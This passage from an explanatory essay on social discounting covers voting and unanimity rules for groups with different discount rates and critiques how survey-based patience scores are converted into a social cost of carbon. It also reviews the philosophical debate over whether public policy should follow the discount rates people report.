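Trading also requires something that people can divide. Villagers can split a meadow into plots and let each owner graze their own as fast as they like. They can't do this with a fishing ground, because the fish move around. Constantine also can't use up his share of a stable climate by 2050 while Patience keeps hers until 2150, because everyone alive at a given time shares the same climate.

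Pakhnin explains that a market can share out a fixed number of tradable emission permits efficiently, but people still have to decide together how many to issue. That number depends on how much weight the group gives to later damage, even though emitters with different discount rates can trade permits with one another.

### Voting

A group could also put its plans to a vote. However, Jackson and Yariv show that majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and must choose among three plans for shared wellbeing:

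| Plan (wellbeing at dates 0, 1 and 2) | Voter with factor 0 | Voter with factor 0.5 | Voter with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A with the votes of the most and least patient voters, C beats B with those of the least patient and middle voters, and A beats C with those of the middle and most patient voters. The outcome depends on the order of the votes or on when the voting stops. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles always exist if there are at least three voters, no majority shares the same discount factor, and people can propose any plan.

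When people who discount the future at different rates vote on a plan over time, the median voter's favourite can lose, although it beats every other option in many elections about a single number, such as a tax rate. Someone can propose changing the median voter's ideal plan by moving a little wellbeing from the middle date to the first and last dates. Impatient voters like the gain at the start, patient voters like the gain at the end, and together they outvote the median voter.

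The median voter's plan wins again if the options are restricted. In a procedure that Pakhnin credits to Nathaniel Beck (1978), each voter nominates their own ideal plan, and the group votes only on those. When the median voter's plan faces a more patient one, everybody less patient than the median voter also prefers the median plan. Voters more patient than the median do the same when it faces a less patient plan, so the median plan wins every contest. In effect, people are voting on a discount rate. Richard Boylan and colleagues find the same result when two candidates compete at each date by proposing how much to consume at that date alone.

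A restricted vote gives a clear and consistent answer, but it leaves out plans that a majority would prefer. It also greatly reduces the influence of zero-discounters. If the economists in the 2014 survey voted on ρ, the median answer of 0.5% would win, and wellbeing in 1,000 years would get a weight of 0.007. Averaging the economists' weights instead would give it a weight of at least 0.25.

### Requiring everyone's agreement

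A more cautious group could judge each project by the lowest value any member gives it. Pakhnin reports that Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique (2018) derived this rule by requiring that the group respect unanimous preferences and that its rankings not depend on the starting date. Under this rule, a project is better than doing nothing only if every member thinks so. A government could apply the rule to a range of discount rates and approve only projects whose benefits exceed their costs at every rate in the range.

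Whether the group accepts a project then doesn't depend on when it starts. Delaying an entire project, including its costs, makes its value smaller for each member but never turns a gain into a loss. A project that everyone supports today will still have everyone's support if it starts in ten years. Timing can still affect the choice between two acceptable projects, because the member who values each one least may change as the projects move further into the future.

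The drawback of this rule is that it gives every member a veto. In the earlier example of a £50 project that returns £1,000 in 200 years, one person with a discount rate of 3% would block it, even if everyone else had a rate of zero. Likewise, one zero-discounter could block a factory that would earn each person £50 now and cause £1,000 of damage in 200 years. A group that disagrees widely about the future will mostly do nothing, which is a poor default when doing nothing also causes harm, as with emissions.

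### Counting the preferences of later generations

All these approaches consider only the preferences of people alive when the decision is made. Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018), whose work Pakhnin also summarises, include those of later generations. They weaken the usual unanimity condition so that the planner is required to prefer a plan only when everyone in every generation prefers it.

This lets a planner be consistent without following a single person. Suppose everyone in every generation has a discount factor of 0.8 per generation, and the planner wants to use 0.95. The planner gives the present generation's preferences a weight of 1, the next generation's 0.15 and the one after that 0.1425. The weight on wellbeing in each generation then adds up as follows:

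- **Next generation:** 0.8 from the present generation's concern for them, plus 0.15 from their own, makes 0.95.
- **The generation after that:** 0.64 from the present generation, 0.12 from the next and 0.1425 from their own makes 0.9025, which is 0.95².

The same pattern holds for all later generations. The present generation discounts its grandchildren's lives, but the grandchildren do not discount their own, so a planner who counts both generations' preferences is more patient than anyone alive. A planner with a discount factor below 0.8 would have to give later generations negative weights.

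Feng and Ke show that when people differ in patience but agree about how much wellbeing a given level of consumption provides, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. If people disagree about that too, it is enough for the planner to be more patient than the most patient person. Pakhnin notes that Andrew Caplin and John Leahy reached a similar conclusion in 2004.

If Feng and Ke are right, a government that copies the average discount rate from a survey of living people is probably using too high a rate, because none of the respondents can speak for people born later. But their condition doesn't determine how much lower the rate should be. In the example, discount factors of 0.81 and 0.99 would both be acceptable, and the choice depends on how much the views of future people should count.

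The planner must also be willing to overrule everyone alive. Given a choice between 10 units of wellbeing for the present generation and 11 for the next, everyone in the example would choose the 10, since they value the 11 at only 8.8. The planner values the 11 at 10.45 and chooses them, a result no election could produce. The model also assumes that later generations will have the same preferences as people today.

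### Young and old

Group members also differ in age, and a low social discount rate may seem to favour the young. Suppose the market return is 4% a year and society discounts at 1%. A 40-year-old who can save freely is indifferent between £1 now and £1.04 next year, when she will be 41. Society values that £1.04 as much as about £1.03 for someone who is 41 today. It should therefore value £1 for a 40-year-old today about 3% more than £1 for a 41-year-old today.

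*When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (Buhai, 2026) shows that this argument works only if the two people are alike in everything except age. In one example, society values an extra pound at 6 if it goes to an old person, 8 if it goes to one young person and 4 if it goes to another of the same age. Whether society favours the young then depends on which young person we compare with the old one.

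The figures may differ partly because some people need the money more. Buhai therefore divides each figure by the value that person places on an extra pound, which is 2 for the old person, 4 for the first young person and 1 for the second. The results are 3, 2 and 4, which reverses both comparisons.

He then simulated an economy in which people earn, save and grow older, and compared people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54. When he compared young and old people in matching financial positions, the result always favoured the younger person. But no chain of such comparisons linked some positions to others, so he could get an overall result only by assuming a scale between the unconnected groups of positions, and the result depended on that assumption. One reasonable choice slightly favoured the older people. When he looked only at the largest connected group that included both ages,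 the result favoured the younger people by an even smaller margin.

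## From survey answers to a carbon price

The social cost of carbon is the discounted damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. A government that weighs costs against benefits should pay for any measure that cuts emissions for less than that per tonne. Much of the damage occurs decades or centuries after the emission, so the estimate depends heavily on ρ and η. Most researchers have used values from North America and Europe.

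Dong, Tol and Wang used the Global Preference Survey instead. *Towards a social cost of carbon with national characteristics* (2024), the published version of *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, found that the preferences of the world's people imply a lower social cost of carbon than economists' preferences do. A year later, *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* used the same survey and found a much higher cost. Both results depend on a conversion from survey scores to discount rates that respondents did not see.

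The three economists give their costs per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $30 per tonne of carbon is about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

### From scores to ρ and η

Dong and colleagues use the survey's patience index as a proxy for ρ and its risk-taking index as a proxy for η. The risk-taking index combines a self-rating with five linked choices between more and less risky lotteries. The link between risk-taking and η is indirect. If extra money quickly loses value for someone as they get richer, a win adds little and a loss hurts a lot, so they should avoid gambles. They also have a reason to discount benefits to richer people in the future.

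Neither index has units, so the survey cannot show whether a patient person has a ρ of 0.5% or 3%. The 2014 survey of discounting specialists gives values of ρ and η, but only for about 180 economists. Dong and colleagues therefore ranked the countries using the public's answers and set the scale using the economists' values.

They did this with a straight line through two points. Among the economists, ρ was 0% at the 5th percentile and 4% at the 95th. Among the 76 countries, average patience was −0.43 at the 5th percentile and 0.68 at the 95th. If a score of 0.68 corresponds to 0% and a score of −0.43 to 4%, the line is

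ρ = 2.46 − 3.60 × patience

The same procedure for η, which ran from 0.2 to 4 among the economists, gives

η = 1.77 − 2.87 × risk-taking

Whenever a line gives a negative value, they replace it with zero. In the second paper they used the same approach for individuals. Here is how it would work for four people, with consumption growing by 2% a year:

| Respondent | Patience score | Risk-taking score | ρ | η | Discount rate on money |
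|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.8 | 6.0% |
| Impatient and cautious | −1 | −1 | 6.1% | 4.6 | 15.3% |
| Patient, average on risk | 1 | 0 | 0 (line: −1.1%) | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Patient and fond of risk | 1 | 1 | 0 (line: −1.1%) | 0 (line: −1.1) | 0% |

The last two people are equally patient. Their rates differ, at 3.5% and zero, only because the second is keener on lotteries.

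The patience scores are only relative, so the scale of the imputed ρ values does not depend on how impatient respondents were in absolute terms. If everyone had been more impatient by the same amount, every imputed ρ would be unchanged.

### Where the zero-discounters come from

Dong and colleagues report that about 5% of respondents have a discount rate of zero (6% in the appendix), although the survey gave nobody a way to show one. These people are zero-discounters on money, with ρ and η both at zero. The weights in one of the paper's formulas imply the following shares:

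| | η above zero | η = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ above zero | 62% | 23% | 85% |
| ρ = 0 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

Of the people surveyed, 15% have an imputed ρ of zero, but two-thirds of them still discount money because their η is positive. The other third, 5% of all people, have zero for both, which is close to the roughly 4% expected by chance if ρ and η were unrelated.

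The line reaches zero at a patience score of 0.68, so everyone who scores between there and the maximum of 2.8 gets a ρ of zero. A respondent at 0.7 gave answers much less patient than the survey allowed and probably turned down some offers well above 3%.

The method more or less fixes the share of countries with an average ρ of zero in advance, because the line assigns zero to the country at the 95th percentile of patience whatever its people answered. In the first paper, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States have an average ρ of zero, which is four countries out of 76, or 5%.

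Individual scores vary far more than country averages. They range from −1.3 to 2.8, while the two country averages that fix the line are 1.1 points apart, so applying the line to individuals extrapolates far beyond the data behind it. Dong and colleagues' statement that 90% of the imputed preferences lie within the economists' range holds for the countries, but the line gives about 38% of individuals a value of zero or below for ρ, η or both.

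Matching individual economists with individual respondents would have been more natural. About 5% of people would then have a ρ of zero, and fewer than 5% would have an η of zero. If ρ and η were unrelated, at most one person in 400 would have a discount rate of zero. Nobody knows whether the public's preferences vary as little as the economists' do, but nothing in the survey shows that they vary several times as much.

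### The 2024 result: a lower price

In the first paper, Dong and colleagues assigned everyone in a country that country's average preferences and calculated one cost of carbon per country. The median economist's preferences imply a cost of $24 per tonne of carbon, while the median country's imply about $10. The median across countries falls to $4 when they are weighted by population.

The cost of carbon falls because most of the world's people live in countries that score lower on patience than rich Western countries, and often lower on risk-taking too. Dong and colleagues report that the cost is substantially higher in the global north than in the south.

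The poorest countries are an exception to that summary. When the countries are sorted into four groups with similar preferences, the average cost is $22 in the richest group and $5 in the group that includes India. The poorest group has the highest cost, at $46, even though its average ρ is about 2.5%. People there say they are willing to take risks, so their imputed η is only 0.3.

Botswana's average preferences, for example, imply a cost of $88 per tonne of carbon, against $38 for the Netherlands, although the Dutch are far more patient. Botswana's ρ is 1.6%, but its η is zero. The difference in cost comes from η, which is estimated from questions about lotteries, so it doesn't show that people in Botswana care more about the future than the Dutch do.

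### The 2025 result: a higher price

For the second paper, Dong and colleagues ran their climate model with the ρ and η of each of the 79,273 people who gave complete answers. They averaged the resulting costs, weighting the respondents to represent the world's population, and compared that average with the cost at average preferences (a ρ of 3.4% and an η of 2.2).

Average preferences imply a cost of $5.4 per tonne of carbon. Calculating the cost implied by each person's preferences and then averaging those costs gives $30.5, or 5.6 times as much. The difference of $25.1 is the Weitzman premium.

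The premium arises because averaging people's costs, like averaging their weights, gives the most patient people the most influence over the value of distant damage. The most common individual cost is about $1 and the median is $7, while 77% of people have a cost below the average of $30.5. These figures imply that the other 23% account for at least 60% of the average, so the high price largely reflects the imputed preferences of a minority.

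The two papers differ more in method than in their findings about typical people. The first uses one set of preferences per country and reports medians, while the second keeps individuals separate and reports a mean. Patience varies mostly within countries, so country averages leave out most of the disagreement. In the first paper, the average of the 76 country costs was $15.4, only 1.7 times the $9.3 that average preferences implied.

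A median of $7 is still well below the median economist's $24. The second paper's claim to reverse the first holds if the right price is the mean of everyone's costs. If a majority vote set the price, the public's preferences would still lower it.

Dong and colleagues also ran their model with the answers from Weitzman's survey of 2,160 economists. The cost was $27.3 at the economists' average rate and $44.2 when calculated for each economist and then averaged, a premium of 62%, compared with 464% for the public. Part of that gap may reflect real disagreement among ordinary people, but the stretched conversion also widens the public's spread.

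The premium appears in every country, ranging from $20 per tonne of carbon in Nicaragua to $139 in the Netherlands. Relative to the cost at average preferences, individual differences raise the cost least in South Africa (3.6 times) and most in Mexico (about 15 times).

### Whose preferences count

The $30.5 gives every person in the world an equal say. Dong and colleagues also combined the country averages in three other ways, in dollars per tonne of carbon:

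| Weighting | Cost at average preferences | Average of costs | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 5.4 | 30.5 | 25.1 |
| One country, one vote | 6.7 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| One dollar, one vote | 7.5 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| By need | 10.3 | 55.4 | 45.1 |

Counting countries equally gives more influence to small countries such as Israel and the Czech Republic. Weighting by economic output gives more influence to the Netherlands and Sweden. The last row weights each country by how poor it is compared with the world average. This gives more influence to countries such as Botswana and Ghana, where a high tolerance for risk again produces a low η.

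The weighting by need differs from the equity weights that economists usually apply to the cost of carbon. Equity weights count a dollar of damage to a poor person more heavily than a dollar to a rich one. Here the damage is a single world total, and the weights change only how much each person's preferences count in valuing it.

### How much rests on the zeros

In the paper's country comparisons, countries with more people at ρ = 0 or η = 0 have higher costs and higher premiums, while the overall spread of time preferences makes no systematic difference. Dong and colleagues note that the premium would hardly change if everyone's preferences moved closer together, but would change if the most patient people moved towards the average. The size of that group depends on the conversion.

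Replacing negative values with zeros also affects the other side of the comparison, because it raises the average ρ. Suppose the line gives two people a ρ of −3% and 9%. Their average is 3%, but it becomes 4.5% when the negative value is set to zero. In the first paper, the population-weighted averages of the countries' preferences were 2.24% for ρ and 1.95 for η, which implied a cost of $8.6. In the second, they were 3.4% and 2.2, which implied a cost of $5.4. Most of that drop probably comes from removing negative values person by person. Comparing $30.5 with $8.6 instead of $5.4 lowers the ratio from 5.6 to 3.5.

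Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because the line would give the most patient respondents a ρ of about −7.6%, and damage a century away would then count thousands of times as much as damage today. But a floor of 0.5% would fit the survey answers just as well as a floor of zero, because people with either rate would answer every question the same way. The higher floor would cut the weight on damage in 300 years by more than three-quarters for anyone who had been at zero.

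For someone with a discount rate of zero, each year of damage counts in full. The total damage they count keeps growing for as long as the damage continues, so it depends on the year in which the modeller stops counting.

Dong and colleagues tested two other versions of the conversion:

| Conversion | Cost at average preferences | Average of costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | $5.4 | $30.5 | 5.6 |
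| Weighted by population | $1.8 | $26.1 | 14.4 |
| Western Europe and North America only | $8.8 | $36.1 | 4.1 |

Weighting by population makes people look more impatient, more averse to risk and more varied. In the first paper's version of this conversion, the three economists also reweighted the specialists to match the world's population. The 14 or so specialists who worked outside Europe and North America, where 86% of the world's people live, therefore received most of the weight in setting the global scale.

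The average cost stays between $26 and $36 across the three versions, while the cost at average preferences varies almost fivefold. The ratio between the two depends mostly on the smaller number, so it is a poor way to describe the finding. Across all the checks in the paper, it ranges from 2.7 to 195. The 195 comes from a damage function in which warming brings benefits at first and harm later. At the high average discount rate, the early benefits nearly cancel the later harm, so the cost at average preferences is close to zero and the ratio becomes huge.

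### From private money to the climate

The conversion also assumes that people who are patient about their own money over one year want society to be patient about the climate over centuries. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this. In the American survey of lives and lottery prizes, people who always took the early money did discount lives more. But Rieger and colleagues found that more patient countries tended to value planning for the future less.

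Dong and colleagues compared their results with actual climate policy. Countries with a higher calculated cost of carbon tend to have higher carbon prices, and the calculated cost is similarly linked to the gap between countries' emission pledges for 2030 and the emissions expected under current policies. These links are clear but far from perfect. Rich countries tend to be more patient and may also find it easier to tax carbon, so income could explain at least part of the links.

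In countries with a higher calculated cost, fewer people were willing to give 1% of their income to reduce emissions, and support for a carbon tax was lower. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if the calculated cost measured how much people want to spend on the climate. Dong and colleagues suggest that people in these countries may be frustrated with government policy. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that answers about private money and lotteries are a poor guide to climate preferences.

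In the first paper, Dong and colleagues also replaced the Global Preference Survey with Hofstede's scores for long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance, which stood in for patience and risk aversion. The countries' costs from the two sources had a correlation of −0.28, so countries with a high cost in one tended slightly to have a low cost in the other. The economists trust Hofstede's data less because they come from employees of multinational companies, who are unusual in poor countries. Still, two plausible measures of how much a country cares about the future should not produce negatively correlated costs.

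Another check used published values of ρ for individual countries, most of them from studies of national discount rates. The published ρ rises by only 0.03 percentage points for each extra point of impatience on the survey's index, compared with 3.6 in the main conversion. With this smaller slope, nearly every country has a cost of about $20 per tonne of carbon. The check is weak evidence against the main conversion, because researchers often set a country's ρ by convention or from its death rate, without asking anyone about patience.

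Differences in the cost of carbon between groups also come mainly from the lottery questions. The average ρ is nearly the same for men (3.1%) and women (3.3%), but women's imputed η is 2.5 and men's is 2.0. The resulting cost of carbon is $30 for women and $39 for men. Younger people's answers imply a higher cost than older people's, mostly because willingness to take risks declines steadily with age, while ρ is flat until 65.

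Economists disagree about whether one number, η, should serve several purposes. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, explain that in the standard framework η determines how much to discount benefits to richer future people, how much to favour poor people today, and how much weight to give to bad outcomes. Some economists use more general models that allow a different value for each. In such a model, we could not infer how much a person discounts damage to their descendants from how much they like lotteries.

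### One simple climate model

Dong and colleagues calculated every cost with one model. It combines a carbon-cycle model from 1987, a climate model from 1981, a standard model of economic growth and the damage estimates from the latest version of Nordhaus's DICE. They assume that nobody reduces emissions and leave out uncertainty about the climate and the economy.

Their assumption that richer societies are less vulnerable to climate change, with an income elasticity of −0.36, lowers the cost considerably. If income per person rises sevenfold, which takes about a century at 2% growth, a given amount of warming does half as much damage relative to income. In Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon* (v2026.1), which covers 14,884 estimates from 528 papers, 81.5% of the estimates assume constant vulnerability and only 17% assume that it falls as incomes rise. The estimates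 in that 17% are $124 per tonne of carbon lower.

The growth forecast also matters, especially for people with a high η. With an η of 2.2, each extra percentage point of growth adds 2.2 points to the discount rate. When Dong and colleagues used growth rates from the past decade instead of their standard scenario, the cost at average preferences rose from $5.4 to $9.8.

The calculations also use the same growth path for everyone, however patient. But if the whole world had the preferences of the most patient 5%, people would save and invest more, the economy would grow faster and emissions would follow a different path. The cost calculated for a zero-discounter is therefore the cost to one such person in a world of people with other preferences.

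The Weitzman premium raises the estimated cost of carbon from very low to low by the standards of other research. After adjusting for inflation and for the later emission year in Tol's database, the $30.5 estimate that includes the premium becomes roughly $45 to $50 per tonne of carbon. The most common published estimates are between $50 and $75, and the mean is $411. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2024) puts the central estimate at around $200. If the researchers had started with a model that produced higher damages, the premium in dollars would probably have been larger.

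### How other researchers handle discounting

Most researchers calculate the cost of carbon from a discount rate they choose, rather than from the combined preferences of many people. That choice can change the result severalfold. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite work by Kevin Rennert and co-authors in which the mean cost per tonne of carbon dioxide is $80 at a discount rate of 3% and $308 at 1.5%.

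Researchers can deal with this by publishing results for several rates so that readers can see the difference. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies from Tol's database to find out how many did so. In the 2000s, when Stern and Nordhaus were arguing about discounting, about 60% of studies gave results for more than one rate. More than half of the studies from 2015 to 2025 used only one.

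Researchers have also mostly stopped weighting damage by the income of the people who suffer it. Almost 40% of studies from 2000 to 2005 used some form of equity weights, compared with fewer than 5% from 2020 to 2025. Most researchers therefore discount damage to future people because those people will be richer and extra money will be worth less to them, but don't apply the same principle to rich and poor people alive at the same time. Equity weights can raise the cost as much as eightfold, according to a study by Brian Prest and colleagues cited by Zito Guerriero and colleagues, so applying the principle consistently could matter more than the Weitzman premium.

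In *Meta-emulation*, Tol found that the published estimates assume too much impatience, judged by both the experts' values of ρ and those from a third source. The evidence on η is less consistent. The experts' answers agree with the values researchers typically use, but Tomáš Havránek's review of many studies implies a higher η. With that value, the published costs would be too high by $52 per tonne of carbon at the median, which would more than cancel the increase from using the economists' values of ρ.

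The published version of *Meta-emulation* corrects for ρ, η, attitudes to risk and the size of climate damage together. The corrected cost is $29 per tonne of carbon higher than the published one at the median and $139 higher at the 95th percentile. Tol co-wrote both papers with Dong and Wang, so his reviews are not fully independent of their work, although the database is public.

An independent team, Moore, Drupp, Rising and colleagues (2024), reached a much higher figure in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*. They combined two decades of published estimates with a survey of experts, who thought those estimates too low, partly because of the discount rates behind them. After the team reweighted the estimates to allow for some of these criticisms, the mean was $283 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about $1,040 per tonne of carbon. That is more than 30 times the $30.5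 from the Global Preference Survey. According to Zito Guerriero and colleagues, the same study attributes about a quarter of the variation among published estimates to the choice of discount rate, so most of it has other causes, such as assumptions about damage.

U.S. federal agencies are no longer supposed to use any of these numbers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14154 immediately after his second inauguration. The order directs agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations, partly on the grounds that the estimates have a poor basis in empirical science.

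## Should public policy follow the discount rates people report?

Even if economists could measure exactly how much each person discounts the future, a government would still have to decide whether to use the results. On the descriptive view, it should. On the prescriptive view, surveys can show how much people care about later generations, but not how much weight those generations deserve.

Some economists on the descriptive side argue instead from rates of return. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, imagine that climate change will cause $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, and that spending $10 trillion today would prevent it. If other investments return 3% a year, the $10 trillion would grow to over $190 trillion, more than enough to pay for the damage. At 2% it would grow to only about $70 trillion, so preventing the damage would be better.

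This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's patience, and it works only if someone actually invests the money, protects it for a century and pays it to the people who suffer the damage. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) made this point in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. If we intend to compensate children for birth defects that our policies cause, we can set aside less money today for a child born in 20 years than for one born next year. If we don't intend to pay, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant, and the later child's disability matters just as much as the earlier child's.

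Since the 1960s, economists have had a way to account for the private investment a project displaces separately from the discount rate, as Robinson (1990) explains in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They raise the project's cost to allow for the displaced investment, then base the discount rate on people's preferences about earlier and later consumption. This doesn't settle whether those preferences should decide how much the future counts.

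### The case for following people's answers

Otto Eckstein in 1957 and Stephen Marglin in 1963 argued that a democratic government should respect its citizens' time preferences, because it is spending their money and economists have no special authority over ethics. Marglin called the opposite view, that the state should correct people's impatience, "authoritarian". William Nordhaus similarly complained that Nicholas Stern's climate review took "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and relied on ethical views that the world's people might not share.

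Overruling people's discount rates also leaves them worse off by their own judgment. Suppose a compulsory scheme takes £100 from a 30-year-old and gives her £181 when she is 60, a return of 2% a year. If she discounts money at 4%, the £181 is worth about £56 to her today, so she loses £44. A person with savings can undo most of this by saving less of her own money. Someone with no savings can't, so forced saving hurts the poor most. The same problem arises between countries, because most of the world's people live in countries that score lower on patience than the rich West, and a low rate chosen in London or Washington would overrule many of them.

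These are good reasons to find out what people want, but they don't support using surveys about private money to do it. Robinson writes that Eckstein and Marglin themselves thought people have lower discount rates for public projects than for their own purchases, and wanted governments to look at political decisions as well as market prices. A person can consistently have both rates. Someone may refuse to give up £100 for the people of 2126, because £100 from one person would make no difference, and still vote for a tax that takes £100 from everybody.

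Market prices don't give a clear answer either. Kemp and Van Doren point out that Nordhaus's recent 4.5% and the Biden administration's 2% both start from the yields on US government bonds but make different allowances for risk and uncertainty. British and Singaporean home prices provide rare evidence about much longer periods. Buyers there can own a home outright or lease it for, say, 100 years, and the price difference shows what they will pay for its use after the lease ends. Millner and Heal describe work by Stefano Giglio and colleagues, who found a discount rate of about 2.6% for these distant benefits, although property returns about 6% a year on average.

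### When economists wanted governments to correct impatience

For most of the history of economics, leading writers treated people's impatience as a fault that policy should make up for. David Hume wrote in 1739 that no human trait causes more fatal mistakes than the preference for the present, and he saw government partly as protection against it. Jeremy Bentham blamed low saving on irrational time preferences. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick extended the argument to other people's lives, writing that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view".

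Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that impatience made people save too little and waste natural resources, and described the government as a trustee for unborn generations. In the 1928 paper that led to the Ramsey rule, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

That changed in the 1930s, when many economists stopped comparing people's happiness and began to measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. On this view, impatience counts as much as any other preference. Philosophers mostly kept the older view. In *Discounting Discounting*, Goodin (1982) examined four arguments for discounting and found only two plausible, neither of which supports a constant rate for all goods. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Goodin says that public policy has no more reason to copy people's impatience than to copy their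 trouble with large numbers.

Robinson, following the philosopher John Broome, argues that people's freedom to make their own mistakes does not require the government to adopt their discount rates. That freedom concerns choices people make for themselves. When the government makes the choice anyway, nobody exercises that freedom, so it should choose what is best for the people affected.

### What a majority can settle

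Parfit thought that the democratic argument confuses the question of whether a community may care less about the distant effects of its policies with the question of whether a government should override a majority that thinks this is permissible. A belief in democracy can answer only the second question. If most citizens wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, their votes would not show that they were right not to care.

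Parfit allowed one partial exception, for policies that affect only the voters who choose them. If those voters accept larger burdens later in exchange for benefits now, they may be foolish without wronging anyone. But most policies also affect children, and nearly every vote has a losing minority who will bear the burdens too.

His argument shows that a survey can't establish the right value of ρ, but not that an official may substitute her own, which is the point on which the two sides disagree. An official may believe that ρ should be zero, use the elected government's 0.5% in her calculations, and campaign in her free time to change it. John Rawls, whom Robinson also quotes, took a similar view of saving for later generations. People can accept a democratic constitution and still think that a particular decision about saving is unjust, and the decision is more open to question because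 the people it injures are absent.

### People who cannot answer

Flood barriers and carbon taxes matter most to people who are not yet born and can't be surveyed. Parents' answers represent their children to some extent. In a model that Millner and Heal use, each generation cares about its own consumption and about everything its children care about, so its concern extends to all later generations, and no generation wants to change the plan it inherits. Even then, a government that counts only living people's preferences gives later generations weight only through their ancestors' concern for them, which Millner and Heal call a "tyranny of the present". Giving any direct weight to the children's own preferences makes the government more patient than the parents, as Feng and Ke also found.

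Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that people discount the future too much even by their own standards, because their choices reflect only how they feel at the time. Suppose a woman of 30 gives her wellbeing at 60 half the weight of her wellbeing now. At 60 she gives full weight to the present and, looking back, half weight to her life at 30. If the two views count equally, each age gets a total weight of 1.5, so there is no discounting. But only her view at 30 affects how much she saves at that age, because at 60 she can no longer change it. The result depends on how people value their own past. If at 60 she still thinks her life at 30 mattered twice as much as her life at 60, the two views agree and the discount remains.

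This weakens the complaint about forced saving but doesn't remove it. The woman who resents the scheme at 30 may be grateful for it at 60, but she may also have needed the £100 more at 30.

A government can also respect people's values without accepting all their beliefs. Millner and Heal compare a planner who imposes her own tastes on others with one who accepts their tastes but uses the best available information. In the American survey about saving lives, many people chose to save people now because they expected technology to protect later generations. If that expectation is wrong for a particular danger, a planner who acts on better information isn't overruling their values.

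### Is the bias about time or about people?

Much of what psychologists know about pure time preference concerns people's own pleasures and pains. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, accepts that such preferences seem to exist but denies that they explain how people treat later generations. Greene argues that the more plausible explanation is social bias, the tendency to care less about people who are more socially distant. Greene also considers social bias a better moral reason than time bias for discounting future people's welfare, and thinks researchers can now measure it well enough for economists to use.

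An example separates the two biases. Suppose you can choose whether a stranger has a painful operation this spring or next spring, and nothing else differs. If you discount pain by date, you should choose next spring, as many people would for themselves. If you only care less about people who are distant from you, you should be indifferent, because the stranger is equally distant in both years. Indifference seems the more natural response.

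Some of the survey evidence also fits Greene's account. When Frederick named people's children's and grandchildren's generations, which draws attention to family, most chose an equal split. Yearly discount rates on lives fall as the delay grows, as they would if people's concern stopped falling once everyone affected was a stranger.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The median American in Cropper and colleagues' survey discounted lives by 16.8% a year over five years, although strangers saved in five years are no more distant than strangers saved today. In Barnfield's British survey, support for a policy fell steadily with the delay, and did so similarly among parents, people without children and people who endorsed equal concern for everyone. Doubts about technology and governments could produce both patterns even if people had no bias about time. So the surveys support Greene's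 claim that people's impatience about their own lives is the wrong guide to later generations, but they don't show that social bias should replace it.

Individuals' social bias also doesn't necessarily give a government reason to discount the future. Suppose everyone gives full weight to themselves and four relatives, and a hundredth of that to each stranger. In a country of 60 million, a person alive today gets a total weight of about 5 from herself and her family and 600,000 from everyone else. A person born in 2126 gets 600,000, all from strangers. These totals are almost equal because almost everyone is a stranger to almost everyone else. Social bias would justify a social discount rate only if people favoured their whole generation over later strangers, as they may favour compatriots over foreigners.

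Parfit thought that a discount of this kind should level off. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he wrote that effects on our children may concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but that it is hard to see why effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth. Suppose our own generation's wellbeing has a weight of 1 and a stranger's has 0.2, and the weight on future wellbeing falls from 1 toward 0.2, with the gap halving every 25 years. Wellbeing in 100 years then has a weight of 0.25, the same as under a constant discount rate of 1.4%. In 500 years its weight is still 0.2, compared with 0.001 under the constant rate.

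Parfit also thought that special ties don't excuse grave harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. If climate damage is a harm we inflict, then on this view kinship gives us no reason to discount it.

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen defends discounting for kinship against Parfit's objections. He identifies other limitations, but argues that they largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as climate policy does. If he is right, kinship is a better reason for using a positive ρ in a worldwide carbon price than in a national flood plan.

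### How much a zero rate asks of the present

Ramsey condemned discounting, but under his own model people would have to save far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kemp and Van Doren cite a modern calculation by the economist Partha Dasgupta, who found that Stern's values, a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 1, imply saving 97.5% of economic output.

The figure follows from the Ramsey rule. If capital returns r a year, the rule says that consumption should grow at (r − ρ)/η. In an economy where all growth comes from saving, output grows at r times the share saved. Setting the two equal gives

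share saved = (r − ρ) / (η × r)

With a return of 4%, the shares are:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| ρ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% | 33% |
| ρ = 1% | 75% | 38% | 25% |

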